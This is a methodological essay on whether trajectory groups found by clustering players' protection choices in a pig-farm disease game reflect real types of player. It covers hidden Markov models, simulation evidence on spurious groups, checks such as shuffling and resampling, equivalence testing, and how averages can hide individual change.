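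For a game like the pig-farm one, the main advantage of these models is that the formula for each group can include the contagion rate, so opportunists can form their own group instead of being scattered among the others. Isomap followed by k-means does not require a formula for the trajectories, so it is more useful for a first look, when the researcher does not yet know their shapes.

### Players who switch strategy in mid-game

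All the methods so far assign each player to one group for the whole game. A hidden Markov model lets the player move between a few strategies, called states, which the researcher cannot observe directly. In the standard version, which *Dynamic Latent Class Structural Equation Modeling* (2025) explains, the next state depends only on the current one. A table lists the probability of staying in each state and of moving to each of the others.

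Suppose a player can be in a bold state, protecting in 20% of rounds, or a cautious state, protecting in 80%. The player starts out bold, has a 5% chance of turning cautious before each round, and never turns back. If the player now protects, the probability that they have become cautious is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17%.

After a second protected round in a row, the probability that the player has changed strategy is 52%. It rises to 83% after a third and 95% after a fourth. A single unusual choice therefore counts mostly as noise, while a run of them counts as a change of strategy. Each state needs separate protection rates for high and low contagion so that a run of high-contagion rounds isn't mistaken for a change.

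Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues combined these models with clustering in *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments* (2022). In their game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Of the 188 participants, 92 played 100 rounds with the same partner and the rest had a new partner every round.

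The researchers first grouped participants by the situations they had faced, such as how often both players had just cooperated. Within each group, they clustered people by how they responded. Defecting against someone who has just defected differs from exploiting someone who has just cooperated, and a single clustering of the choices could confuse the two. This two-step method could also help in the pig-farm game, where a player with five early infections has had a different experience from a player with none. Hierarchical clustering and a network-based method gave results similar to those of k-means.

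Montero-Porras and colleagues then fitted a hidden Markov model to each of the resulting 19 subgroups. They allowed up to four states and did not let players return to an earlier one. For most subgroups with fixed partners, one state was enough. In one subgroup, people at first answered defection with defection, then moved to a second state in which both partners cooperated.

They also fitted separate models to rounds 1–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76–100. Participants with fixed partners mostly tried different things in the first 25 rounds and settled into a clearer pattern afterwards. Two people explored for 25 rounds, defected for the next 50 and cooperated only in the last 25. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that experiments with fewer than 25 rounds capture mainly the learning phase. If the pig-farm game took as long to learn, players spent most of its 32 rounds learning, and some of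 the changing players might have settled down if the game had continued. But the pig-farm game may have been quicker to learn, because a disease that follows fixed rules is easier to learn about than a partner who reacts to each move. The subgroups averaged about ten people each, so the details of their models are uncertain.

Models with one-way states suit players who learn something and stick to it, but not players whose attention comes and goes. *HMM for Discovering Decision-Making Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning Experiments* (2024) therefore uses a model in which people can switch between an engaged state, where they learn from rewards, and a lapsed state, where they choose at random. People with major depression spent more of the task in the lapsed state than healthy participants. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) uses the same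 two states in a model of how evidence builds up before each choice, and *Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* (2026) extends the approach to several tasks at once.

These studies examined attention and learning from rewards, not choices between lotteries, but a lapsed state would also be useful in modelling a long risk game. In such a game, k-means could place players who have merely lost concentration in the rising or falling group. Decision times alone would not identify these players. Lapsed choices in the 2024 study were faster than engaged ones, but the fastest players in the pig-farm game were consistent and almost never bought protection. A model with a lapsed state can tell the two apart because it classes choices as lapsed when they no longer depend on the contagion rate and are split about evenly between buying and not buying protection.

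## Testing whether the groups are real

A clustering algorithm returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, whether or not distinct types of player exist. K-means set to produce four groups will divide the heights of a thousand adults into four, from short to tall, even though there are no gaps between them. Trajectory groups can fail to be real in two ways. The apparent changes in the rising and falling groups may be no larger than chance would produce. Or the players may really have changed, but by amounts that vary smoothly from one player to the next, so that the groups only divide a continuum.

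Latent-class models can also produce groups that aren't real, even when the researcher uses a measure of fit to choose the number of groups. These models assume a shape for the scores within each group, often a bell curve. If the scores of the whole population are lopsided, several bell curves added together fit them better than one, so the model adds groups. Caution scores are far from bell-shaped, since 588 of the 1,095 players belong to groups whose typical score is close to 0 or 1.

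### Four courses that keep turning up

Studies that follow people's drinking over several years often report the same four groups: consistently low, rising, falling and consistently high. When plotted together, the four curves cross like the strings in a game of cat's cradle. In *Alcohol use trajectories and the ubiquitous cat's cradle*, Sher, Jackson and Steinley (2011) asked whether the method used to find the groups produces this pattern. They noticed that the same four groups turned up in studies of people of different ages, followed for different lengths of time.

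If the groups are real types, the courses a study finds should depend on the age at which it begins. For example, if some people start drinking heavily at about 20, a study that begins at 18 should show their drinking rising, but one that begins at 21 should show it already high. Sher and colleagues tested this using eight measurements of heavy drinking taken over four years from 3,720 college students. They repeated the analysis with different starting ages, durations and numbers of measurements. The results varied somewhat, but the four courses tended to emerge whatever the starting age or duration.

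This shows that finding these four courses is weak evidence for four types of drinker, although some students' drinking may still have changed. The pig-farm game produced the same four courses.

These four groups are so common partly because a score with a floor and a ceiling leaves little room for anything else. A player can only start low or high and end low or high. Wheeler (2022), in *State dependence and trajectory models*, makes a similar point about yes-or-no data and shows by simulation that habit alone can produce all four combinations. The simulation has 1,500 people who each make 15 yes-or-no choices, and it doesn't divide them into types. Everyone starts with a random tendency to say yes, and each new value of that tendency is 0.9 times the last one plus a random amount. By the last choice, a person's tendency has a correlation of only about 0.23 with its value at the first.

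Wheeler fitted a group-based trajectory model with five groups to these data. The groups were low, high, rising, falling, and rising then falling. For four of the five, members' average probability of belonging to their group was between 0.75 and 0.89, which researchers usually regard as good. People in the rising group had become more likely to say yes, but only because their tendencies had drifted upwards by chance, so there was no reason to expect the rise to continue in a sixteenth round.

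### Simulations with known answers

The largest test of this kind is Shader and Beauchaine (2021), *A Monte Carlo evaluation of growth mixture modeling*. In a Monte Carlo study, researchers repeatedly generate artificial data with a known answer and count how often a method recovers it. Shader and Beauchaine created data with one to four groups under 1,955 combinations of conditions, such as sample size, the shape of the distribution and the pattern of change, and ran each combination 1,000 times.

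The growth mixture models often found too many or too few groups, so a researcher cannot correct the count by always subtracting one. When there was only one group but its scores were lopsided or had unusual tails, the models often found several. When there were two, they did well only if one group changed steeply. With three or four, they worked mainly when the samples were large and the groups started far apart, and otherwise they often found too few.

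Researchers usually check a set of groups by measuring how confidently the model assigns people to them. *Does group-based trajectory modeling estimate spurious trajectories?* (Mésidor, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) examined how well such checks work in six simulated data sets, most with 500 people measured five times.

| Simulated data | True groups | Groups found | Average probability | Relative entropy |
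|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three distinct courses | 3 | 3 | Good | Good |
| One course much steeper than the others | 3 | 2 | Good | Good |
| Courses that overlap at some times | 3 | 3, with wrong shapes | Poor for one group | Poor |
| Courses that spread out over time | 3 | 6 | Good | Good |
| A smooth continuum | None | 3 | Good | Poor |
| No pattern over time | None | 4 | Good | Poor |

The average probability is the mean probability of membership among the people assigned to a group, and the usual threshold is 0.70. Relative entropy runs from 0, when everyone is equally likely to belong to every group, to 1, when every assignment is certain. Its usual threshold is 0.80, which is much harder to meet. If there are two groups and every player has an 88% probability of belonging to their assigned group, the average probability is 0.88, well above its threshold, but the relative entropy is only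 0.47. Reaching 0.80 would require a probability of about 97% for every player.

Two wrong answers still passed both checks. Mésidor and colleagues also tried a model that lets members of a group differ in level, and it correctly found no groups in either of the last two data sets. But they simulated each case only once, so the table shows what can go wrong, not how often.

The methods can find groups that do exist. In *Latent class analysis was accurate but sensitive in data simulations*, Green (2014) defended them against an earlier study that had urged great caution. Green simulated 588 people in four groups (stable high, stable low, rising and falling) and set the analysis to look for four groups. It put about 95% of people in the right group, but only about 75% when Green doubled the random variation.

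Green's result, however, answers a different question from the other simulations. If a method finds four groups both when there are four and when there are none, finding four is little evidence that they exist. Skardhamar (2010), in *Distinguishing Facts and Artifacts in Group-Based Modeling*, fitted trajectory groups to artificial data without meaningful groups and likewise concluded that the method, as crime researchers generally use it, cannot provide evidence for or against distinct types of offender.

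### Two kinds of player who never change

Two simple cases show how much drift a researcher should expect to see in players who have none. In the first, all 1,095 players toss a coin before each round and buy full protection if it lands heads. As before, their half-differences have a standard deviation of 0.18 by chance alone. The researcher then puts everyone with a positive half-difference in a "rising" group and everyone with a negative one in a "falling" group, and splits the 14% with a half-difference of zero between the two groups at random.

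The average half-difference is then about +0.14 in the rising group and −0.14 in the falling group, even though nobody has changed. The gap appears because the split puts players whose scores rose by chance in one group and players whose scores fell by chance in the other. An ordinary significance test would not reveal the problem, because it assumes that the researcher formed the groups without looking at the scores. With about 548 players in each group, both averages would be some 30 standard errors from zero.

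Plotting medians exaggerates the gap further. In the rising group, about 43% of players protect in each round of the first half and 57% in each round of the second. Each score here is either 0 or 1, so the group's median is 0 when fewer than half protect and 1 when more than half do. The median would therefore almost certainly be 0 in all of the first 16 rounds and 1 in all of the last 16, as if every player had switched. Langle-Chimal and colleagues plot their four groups by median. Their caution scores can also take values between 0 and 1, which reduces the effect, but plotting means would avoid it.

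The second case is a game played only by perfect opportunists, who follow the contagion rate without noise. If h of the 16 high-contagion rounds fall in the second half, an opportunist's half-difference is (h − 8)/8. Since the treatments come in random order, h has a standard deviation of 1.44, so the half-difference again has a standard deviation of about 0.18.

| High-contagion rounds in the second half | Half-difference | Share of opportunists |
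|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 28% |
| 7 or 9 | −0.125 or +0.125 | 44% |
| 6 or 10 | −0.25 or +0.25 | 21% |
| 5 or fewer, 11 or more | At least 0.375 in either direction | 8% |

Clark and colleagues classed 40.7% of players as opportunists, which would be about 446 of the 1,095. If those 446 followed the contagion rate perfectly, about 129 of them would have a half-difference of at least 0.25 in either direction. A researcher who ignored the treatments could easily mistake those 129 for learners.

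### What the two cases imply for the pig-farm groups

Neither case shows that the published groups are artefacts. Both cases sort players by half-difference, which depends on the order of the rounds. Isomap and k-means do not use that order, so reordering the rounds in the same way for everybody would produce exactly the same groups. With coin-tossers, such an algorithm would not tend to separate those who protect early from those who protect late. If it split them in two, the groups' half-differences would typically be only about 0.03 from zero.

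The published curves, by contrast, rise and fall gradually. A method that ignores time is unlikely to produce gradual curves from independent coin tosses, so the scores in neighbouring rounds are probably related. Drift would explain this, but so would habit. If every player repeated their last choice three-quarters of the time and otherwise switched, none would have a lasting trend. Their half-differences would still have a standard deviation of 0.29, and splitting the players by sign would give groups averaging about +0.23 and −0.23. Habit also makes early versus late protection one of the main ways players differ, so Isomap can detect that difference.

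A group whose average score climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 has a half-difference of about 0.31, which is more than twice the figure for coin-tossers but not far above the figure for players with habits. Langle-Chimal and colleagues report neither baseline, so it is unclear how much of the change in their rising and falling groups is drift.

### Checks on the groups

The first test is to shuffle the order of each player's scores, as in the test for a single player, and then repeat the whole grouping procedure, including the choice of the number of groups. Doing this perhaps 1,000 times shows how far apart the groups' half-differences tend to be when the order is random. The groups in the original data should be further apart than those in nearly all of the shuffled data sets.

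Passing this test shows only that the order of the rounds matters. Other comparisons preserve more of real players' behavior, so they rule out more alternative explanations.

| Comparison players | What they share with the real players | What a clear difference rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Scores shuffled freely | Overall level | Independent noise |
| Scores shuffled within each contagion level | Level and response to contagion | Noise and the order of treatments |
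| Simulated players with habits but no trend | Level, response and runs of similar choices | Habit as well |
| Simulated players whose slopes vary smoothly | All of these, plus lasting change | Change that is only a matter of degree |

Only the last comparison tests for types. It uses a multilevel model to estimate how players' slopes vary, creates artificial players from that model, and clusters them. If the artificial players form the same four groups as the real ones, the data are not evidence for four types. The comparison can also directly support a continuum. Wheeler describes another simulation in which a continuous model scored clearly better on measures of fit than one with groups.

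Next, the researcher should remove the effect of the treatments before clustering, using the same regression as for a single player and estimating the contagion effect separately for each player. Suppose the average effect is 0.4 and the researcher instead subtracts it from everybody's high-contagion scores. An opportunist, whose own effect is 1, still has an effect of 0.6, and a player who always protects now seems to protect less when contagion is high. The order of the treatments would then create false trends in both players' scores.

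Another safeguard is to cluster players using only the odd-numbered rounds, then calculate each group's half-difference from the even-numbered ones. If the researcher splits coin-tossers by the sign of their half-difference in the odd rounds, the groups' half-differences are about +0.20 and −0.20 in those rounds but very close to zero in the even ones. If a rising group of real players has a half-difference of 0.40 in the odd rounds and 0.25 in the even ones, 0.25 is the better estimate of how much it changed.

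Habit weakens this check because players tend to repeat in round 6 what they chose in round 5. If players repeat their last choice three-quarters of the time, groups formed on the odd rounds would be at about +0.24 and −0.24 in those rounds, and still at about +0.18 and −0.18 in the even rounds. The even rounds therefore need the same comparison with simulated habitual players.

Resampling shows whether the groups depend on a few unusual people. The researcher draws 1,095 players at random from the original 1,095, allowing repeats, so each sample contains about 63% of the original players. After clustering each sample, the researcher records how often two players who were originally grouped together are grouped together again. A group that disappears from a third of the samples deserves little trust. But even a group that always reappears may be an arbitrary division of a continuous range.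 For example, dividing adults into short and tall at the average height would give almost the same result in every sample, even though height varies continuously.

Analysts also need to vary the number of groups, because measures of fit are a poor guide to it. In Green's simulations with four true groups, the Bayesian information criterion kept improving up to eight or more groups when random variation was low or moderate. One extra group just split the falling players in two, mainly by their score at a single measurement. In Wheeler (2021), *Simulating Group Based Trajectories (in R)*, fit statistics were only slightly better for the correct three groups than for four. Klijn, Weijenberg and colleagues propose charting several criteria side by side for each number of groups to show whether they agree.

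Researchers should also plot individual players, not only the groups' average curves. In *Trajectories are not real*, Wheeler (2016) plotted individuals from groups that had passed all the usual tests, where most people had a very high probability of belonging to their assigned group. The individual lines blended together, with essentially no separation between the groups.

The period analysed can matter even more than the number of groups. Fairlie, Bernstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of measurement timing on subgroup identification using growth mixture modeling*, analysed the drinking of 2,686 young Americans over 12 survey waves and found five groups, the largest with 71% of the sample. Using only the first six waves put 14% of people in a different group, and using only the last seven put 62% in a different one. Placing everyone in the largest group would have misclassified only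 29%. Fairlie and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat such groups as existing in the population.

In the pig-farm game, a researcher could cluster rounds 1–24 and rounds 9–32 separately. Some players should move between groups even if the original groups are sound. For example, someone who rises until round 10 and then always protects is a riser over the whole game but an always-protecting player from round 11 on. The researcher would therefore check whether the moves match the original curves' predictions.

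The last check is to repeat the study with new players, with the number of groups and every other setting fixed in advance. As a first step, researchers could divide the existing 1,095 players at random, develop the groups on one half and test them on the other. Finding the same four shapes would prove little, since studies of drinking have repeatedly found them too. A stricter test would be to predict the size of each group, the round in which the rising and falling curves cross, and differences in something that wasn't used to form the groups.

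In *Are Alcohol Trajectories a Useful Way of Identifying At-Risk Youth?*, Vachon, Krueger and colleagues (2017) derived several drinking trajectories from data on 3,762 twins aged 11 to 29. The groups ranged from light to heavy use and kept the same order at every age. They also fell into that order on outside evidence, namely other drug use, psychiatric disorders, personality and intelligence, as we would expect if the groups were steps on a single scale of severity. In the pig-farm game, decision times are outside evidence because the clustering did not use them. Changing players took longer to decide than stable ones, but this too could be a matter of degree, with players taking longer the more they think about each round.

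### Types or approximations

Many researchers who use trajectory groups accept that people do not fall into distinct types. Nagin and Tremblay (2005), in *Developmental Trajectory Groups*, call it a misconception that individuals actually belong to a group. They add that the number of groups in a sample is not fixed, and that members do not follow their group's curve exactly. On this view, the groups approximate a continuous distribution, as the bars of a histogram do, so researchers can use them without assuming they are real.

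Sampson and Laub (2005), in *Seductions of Method*, reply that this defence is inconsistent with Nagin and Tremblay's earlier recommendation to use the method for asking whether certain types of people develop differently. They object that "a model cannot be said to discover what it assumes". Their example is a well-known theory by the psychologist Terrie Moffitt, in which persistent offenders and those who offend only in adolescence are two distinct kinds of people. If the groups are only approximations, they argue, the theory explains something that does not exist. They accept that some people offend chronically and that the method is useful for describing patterns, but they object to treating chronic offenders as a separate category with its own causes.

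Sampson and Laub are right about what the method can prove, but approximate groups can still be useful. If players' true half-differences follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.11, dividing the players into thirds gives a falling group with a mean of −0.12, a flat group with a mean of 0 and a rising group with a mean of +0.12. The three means capture 79% of the variance, which is good enough for a plot or a short description.

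How well the approximation works with real data depends on the kind of score. In *Factors Affecting the Adequacy and Preferability of Semiparametric Groups-Based Approximations*, Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) simulated people whose levels and slopes varied continuously and tested how well groups could recover that variation. These are some of the results from the online appendix, for samples of 1,000 people.

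| Scores | Distribution of people | Method | Variance of levels (true value 1.00) | Variance of slopes (true value 0.150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Bell-shaped | 7 groups | 0.98 | 0.122 |
| Yes or no | Bell-shaped | 3 groups | 1.02 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no | Bell-shaped | Multilevel model | 1.00 | 0.151 |
| Yes or no | Skewed | 3 groups | 0.92 | 0.044 |
| Yes or no | Skewed | Multilevel model | 1.73 | 0.132 |

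With yes-or-no scores, the groups recovered differences in level well but missed more than two-thirds of the variance in slopes, the part that matters for drift. In another test, where "yes" was less rare and levels were unrelated to slopes, four groups recovered 0.118 of the 0.150. The multilevel model did much better on slopes but badly overestimated the variation in levels when the distribution was skewed. Caution scores fall between the two kinds of data because they can take intermediate values but tend to cluster at 0 and 1. A researcher who wants to know how much players differ in drift should therefore start with a multilevel model, then use groups to check whether its assumptions hide something.

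Approximate groups are enough to show that a sample contains both rising and falling trajectories, provided that the change exceeds the baselines. They do not support reporting that 46% of players are changing players, because that figure depends on where the algorithm draws the boundaries. They also do not justify treating individuals differently. Langle-Chimal and colleagues hope to identify people who are prone to change and direct interventions at them, but two players on either side of a boundary may be almost identical. If drift is a continuum, each player's estimated slope, with its margin of error, is a better basis for choosing who receives an intervention than a group label.

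## Why averages of profit, infections and investment hide the change

Even when a study follows a thousand players through 32 rounds, its published figures can look the same whether or not the players changed. Averaging a player's scores over the whole game discards their order, so the average can't show whether they rose or fell. When scores are averaged across players, one player's rise can cancel out another's fall. Outcomes such as profit can hide a change even in a single player, because different strategies can earn the same amount.

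### Averaging over rounds and over players

Suppose one player's caution score climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.9, while another's falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

| Round | Rising player | Falling player | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average over the game | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

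The bottom row gives both players the same score as someone who never moves from 0.5. The right-hand column is flat although both players have changed a great deal. Their half-differences, +0.41 and −0.41, still distinguish them.

An average can mislead even when the two groups differ in size. Langle-Chimal and colleagues put 279 players in one changing group and 228 in the other. Suppose the larger group rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller one fell from 0.9 to 0.1, and the remaining 588 players stayed at 0 or 1. The average over all 1,095 players would rise only from 0.44 to 0.48, although almost half of them had changed by 0.8. If the larger group had fallen and the smaller one had risen, the average would drop from 0.48 to 0.44, and a reader might conclude that players in general had grown slightly bolder.

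Breaking the average down by age, sex or occupation helps only if those categories separate people whose figures rise from people whose figures fall. If each category contains both, the researcher gets several flat lines instead of one.

### Strategies that earn the same

Now suppose each $1,000 level of protection cuts the chance of a $25,000 infection by 4 percentage points, so it prevents exactly $1,000 of expected loss.

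| Protection | Chance of infection | Price | Expected loss from infection | Total expected cost | Standard deviation of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Low | 16% | $1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $9,200 |
| Medium | 12% | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $8,100 |
| High | 8% | $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $6,800 |

A player could go from never protecting to always protecting without any change in expected profit. The change would show up in infections, which average 6.4 over 32 rounds without protection and 2.6 with full protection. In profits, it would show up only in their spread, which few studies compare.

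This is awkward because a game with such payoffs is otherwise good for studying risk attitude. The average return gives players no reason to prefer one level over another, so what they buy depends more on how they feel about the risk.

The pig-farm game comes close to this when contagion is low. Clark and colleagues estimate from their simulated rounds that a player earns on average $12,204 per round with no protection, $12,358 with low, $11,400 with medium and $11,406 with high. Moving from the best choice to the worst costs less than $1,000 a round, or two cents in real money. When contagion is high, the estimates range from a loss of $2,044 with low protection to a gain of $4,858 with high protection, so profit is much more informative in those rounds.

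### What the pig-farm groups earned

The median number of infections was 4 among players who always protected, 5 in both groups that changed and 6 among players who almost never protected. Langle-Chimal and colleagues found no significant difference in profit between any groups (all p-values were at least 0.51).

The infection figures are what averaging over the whole game would produce. A player who spends half the game playing like someone who always protects and half like someone who never protects should have about 5 infections, whichever half comes first. Counting infections separately in each half would show the difference. A rising group should have about 3 in the first half and 2 in the second, and a falling group the reverse. With more than 200 players in each group, a gap of one infection would be easy to detect. Since the algorithm grouped players by caution scores, these counts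 would also be a partly independent check on the groups.

The profits are harder to explain. Full protection costs $3,000 a round, or $96,000 over the game. Avoiding two infections, at $25,000 each, saves only $50,000. Players who always protected should therefore have finished about $46,000 behind those who never did, and a difference that large should have been visible.

The median profits of about $150,000 are also far below what either published description of the game implies. The table compares the two descriptions with a third possibility. The last two rows use Clark and colleagues' formula, in which infected players do not pay for that round's protection.

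| What a round earns | Always protects, 4 infections | Never protects, 6 infections |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 in every round (Langle-Chimal and colleagues) | $604,000 | $650,000 |
| $15,000 if the farm stays healthy (Clark and colleagues) | $236,000 | $240,000 |
| $12,000 if the farm stays healthy (worked backwards from the profits) | $152,000 | $162,000 |

A healthy round worth about $12,000 would explain both the level of the profits and why the groups earned similar amounts. Neither paper gives that figure, so it is only a guess at what the software did.

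The recorded profits are probably right, judging by a version of the game with a single contagion rate. *Emulating Agricultural Disease Management* (Clark, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) reports that 50 online workers earned an average of $172,620 in game money in that version, or $7.35 at the study's exchange rate. This is consistent with the workers' average bonus of $7.93, which also included the prize from a small lottery task.

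The simulated infection rates predict a large difference in profit, which is another puzzle. The totals below combine 16 low-contagion and 16 high-contagion rounds.

| Strategy | Expected infections | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 7.8 | $168,000 |
| Always protect fully | 3.3 | $260,000 |
| Protect fully in one half of the game only | 5.6 | $214,000 |
| Protect fully only when contagion is high | 4.2 | $273,000 |

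The third row assumes equal numbers of high-contagion rounds in each half. By these estimates, constant protection prevents 4.5 infections and earns about $93,000 more than no protection. The real groups differed by only two infections. This difference may be smaller partly because the least cautious group bought some protection, and because players need three turns to build full protection, which the simulated farms may have had from the start.

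Luck adds a lot of noise to any comparison of profits, so one player's final profit is weak evidence of how they played. Under the simulated rates, the number of infections has a standard deviation of 1.7 for a player who always protects and 2.2 for one who never does. Each infection costs $25,000, so this variation alone gives a player's profit a standard deviation of about $41,000 to $56,000.

Total investment can separate the two stable groups from each other, but not risers from fallers. A player who moves steadily from no protection to full protection spends about $48,000 over the game, and so does a player who moves the other way. Investment should still be more informative than profit or infections, because players choose it directly, but the published comparison is unclear. Langle-Chimal and colleagues give p-values of both 0.056 and 0.0024 for the same difference in investment. Only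 the second is below the usual 5% threshold, so readers cannot tell whether the groups differed until someone reruns the test.

### What a non-significant difference means

A result of p = 0.51 does not show that the groups earned the same. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that a study with such a result may have been too small to detect a difference. To support a claim that a difference is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test or a similar method based on intervals.

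The researcher first chooses the margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter, and then usually runs two one-sided tests. One test checks whether the data rule out a difference as large as the margin in one direction, and the other checks the opposite direction. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can call the groups equivalent. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

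In the version with a single contagion rate, Clark and colleagues compared the 50 online workers with 50 people recruited at a pork industry fair.

| | Average profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | $172,620 | $38,613 |
| Pork fair recruits | $163,740 | $48,997 |

The difference of $8,880 is not significant (p = 0.29). Its standard error is about $8,800, which gives a 90% interval from −$5,800 to +$23,500. The data are compatible with the fair recruits doing slightly better, or doing worse by nearly the cost of one extra infection. The two groups clearly fail the equivalence test with a margin of $10,000 (p = 0.45) but pass with a margin of $25,000 (p = 0.04).

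Researchers should set the equivalence margin before seeing the data because the result depends so much on it. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020), which used equivalence tests to study whether real payments change people's choices between sooner and later rewards, notes that a wider margin makes equivalence easier to find. In a game, the margin could be the cost of one infection or an amount of real money too small for players to care about.

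Published null results often fail such a test. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) applied it to cancer biology experiments that the original researchers had interpreted as showing no effect. One experiment narrowly failed, with a p-value of 0.06, and its replication narrowly passed, with 0.04. In another case, the original and the replication both failed, with p-values of 0.75 and 0.88, because both estimates lay outside the margin.

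The pig-farm groups are larger, so they might allow a more precise comparison. If profits had a standard deviation of about $45,000, as in the single-contagion version, the difference in average profit between the 251 constant protectors and the 337 players who almost never protected would have a standard error of about $3,800. A p-value of 0.51 or more would then mean a difference of at most $2,500, and the 90% interval would extend no further than about $8,700 from zero. The two groups would therefore be equivalent within a margin of $10,000. However, the published test may not have compared the players' average profits, and the standard deviation may not be the same for these groups.

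Even a successful equivalence test would show only that the two groups earned about the same. They played about as differently as the game allows, so equal profits cannot be evidence that the groups behaved similarly or that their behaviour stayed the same.

### Half the students changed and the average did not

The Italian repetition of the Santa Barbara experiment is the clearest example of averages hiding change. In May 2024, Caferra and colleagues recruited 97 economics students in Bari and gave each of them two tasks, a gamble menu and a price list. As before, students made a first choice in each task, did 24 unpaid practice rolls, and then made a last choice. Seventy-two students completed both tasks correctly and 25 completed one, which gives 169 pairs of first and last choices.

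The experimenters used two menus, the six-gamble version from Santa Barbara and the common five-gamble version. They also used two price lists with the same prizes, one with ten rows and the other with twenty, where the odds changed in smaller steps.

| Task | Students | Moved to riskier | Moved to safer | Unchanged | Mean before and after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-gamble menu | 41 | 10 | 11 | 20 | Row 3.36, then 3.29 | 0.34 |
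| Five-gamble menu | 47 | 16 | 7 | 24 | Row 2.44, then 2.78 | 0.37 |
| Ten-row price list | 42 | 10 | 5 | 27 | 5.76 safe choices, then 5.47 | 0.69 |
| Twenty-row price list | 39 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 11 safe choices, then 11 | 0.73 |

(One table in the paper gives the two menus' sample sizes the other way round, but the totals for each order of tasks add up only with the numbers here.)

On the six-gamble menu, just over half the students changed rows, but the mean moved by only 0.07 of a row. Most of the 21 who changed moved a short way, and only three went from a risk-averse choice to a risk-seeking one. On the twenty-row price list, two-thirds of the students changed rows, but the mean was 11 both times.

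Half the students picked a different row on the six-gamble menu, but the average row stayed steady. The 90% interval for the average change, calculated from the published standard deviations and correlation, runs from about −0.47 to +0.33 of a row. The average would therefore pass an equivalence test that rules out a shift of half a row in either direction.

Only the five-gamble menu shows any hint of a common direction, with 16 students moving to a riskier gamble and seven to a safer one. Caferra and colleagues' preferred test gives p = 0.051 for this shift, and its results for the other three tasks are not close to significant. Over all four tasks, 85 of the 169 pairs of choices differed, with 48 changes towards risk and 37 towards safety. These results make it hard to accept the paper's statement that there is evidence of increasing risk aversion.

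The paper also reports significant results for movement in both directions on most of the tasks, but these tests compare the number of students who moved in one direction with half the sample. Ten out of 41 is significantly less than half, which shows only that most students did not move to a riskier gamble. A test for a common direction should compare the ten who moved to riskier gambles with the 11 who moved to safer ones.

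The twenty-row price list had both the most changes and the highest correlation between first and last choices. Small shifts that would not show up on a menu are visible on a list with many rows, and students could move by a row or two while keeping roughly the same rank in the group. The share of people who change can therefore be compared between tasks only if the tasks have steps of similar size.

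Caferra and colleagues interpret the lower correlations on the menus as a sign that practice had a stronger effect there. Noise is an equally good explanation, because a menu records one choice, while a price list adds up ten or twenty. The experiment had no group that chose twice without practice, so it can't separate the two explanations. Caferra and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the changes could also come from tiredness, a wish for variety, or the tendency of extreme first answers to be followed by more ordinary ones.

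A modest amount of noise would be enough to make choices differ about this often. Suppose each student has a fixed favourite among the six gambles, picks it 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other five at random. Two choices by the same student would then differ 49% of the time, compared with the 51% that Caferra and colleagues observed. Such noise would also move similar numbers of students in each direction, unless most favourites were near one end of the menu.

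One result suggests that some of the changes had a pattern. The experimenters counted the mistakes students made when writing down their practice rolls and payoffs. On the price lists, each extra mistake was associated with about 0.07 more safe choices at the end, after adjusting for the student's first answer. The menus showed no such relationship. Confusion about the price list may have led some students to choose the safer option, but the experimenters did not assign the mistakes, so other differences between careful and careless students could also explain the result. As in Santa Barbara, luck in the practice rolls made no detectable difference.

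### Smooth averages from sudden switches

Averages can also mislead about how people change. For example, 31 players might each start with no protection and then switch to full protection for good, one after round 1, another after round 2, and so on through round 31. The average score in round r is then (r − 1)/31, which rises in a straight line from 0 in round 1 to 1 in round 32, even though each player switched all at once.

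Psychologists have known about this problem for a long time. According to *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on learning in animals, Krechevsky insisted in the 1930s that researchers study individuals as individuals. In 1956, the psychologist William Estes worked out which curves keep their shape when averaged. *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a textbook chapter on fitting models to data, gives his rule of thumb that a curve keeps its shape if each of its parameters either stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on the trial number.

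The straight line used to measure drift passes this test, because the average of many such lines is another line with their average level and slope. An exponential learning curve, a + b·e^(−cx), fails because the parameter c is inside the exponent. A sudden switch also fails, because the round when it happens does not multiply anything. Passing the test guarantees only that the average has the same shape as the individual curves. If half the players have a slope of +0.026 and half have a slope of −0.026, their average is a straight line with a slope of zero.

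Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, demonstrated the problem with 50 simulated learners, who sorted items into two categories over 100 blocks of six trials. Each learner guessed at first and then suddenly became almost perfect. This jump came around block 50 on average, but its timing varied widely. The average learning curve rose gradually, unlike the curve of any individual learner.

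Their remedy was a backward learning curve, a method the psychologist Hayes introduced in 1953. The researcher lines learners up by the moment each one reached a fixed standard, rather than by block number, and then averages their results. With the simulated learners, this recovered the sudden jump. Smith and Ell then applied the method to two experiments in which people learned a sorting rule. Accuracy rose from 56% before the transition to 97% after it in one experiment, and from 55% to 96% in the other. Nearly all of the rise came between two successive blocks.

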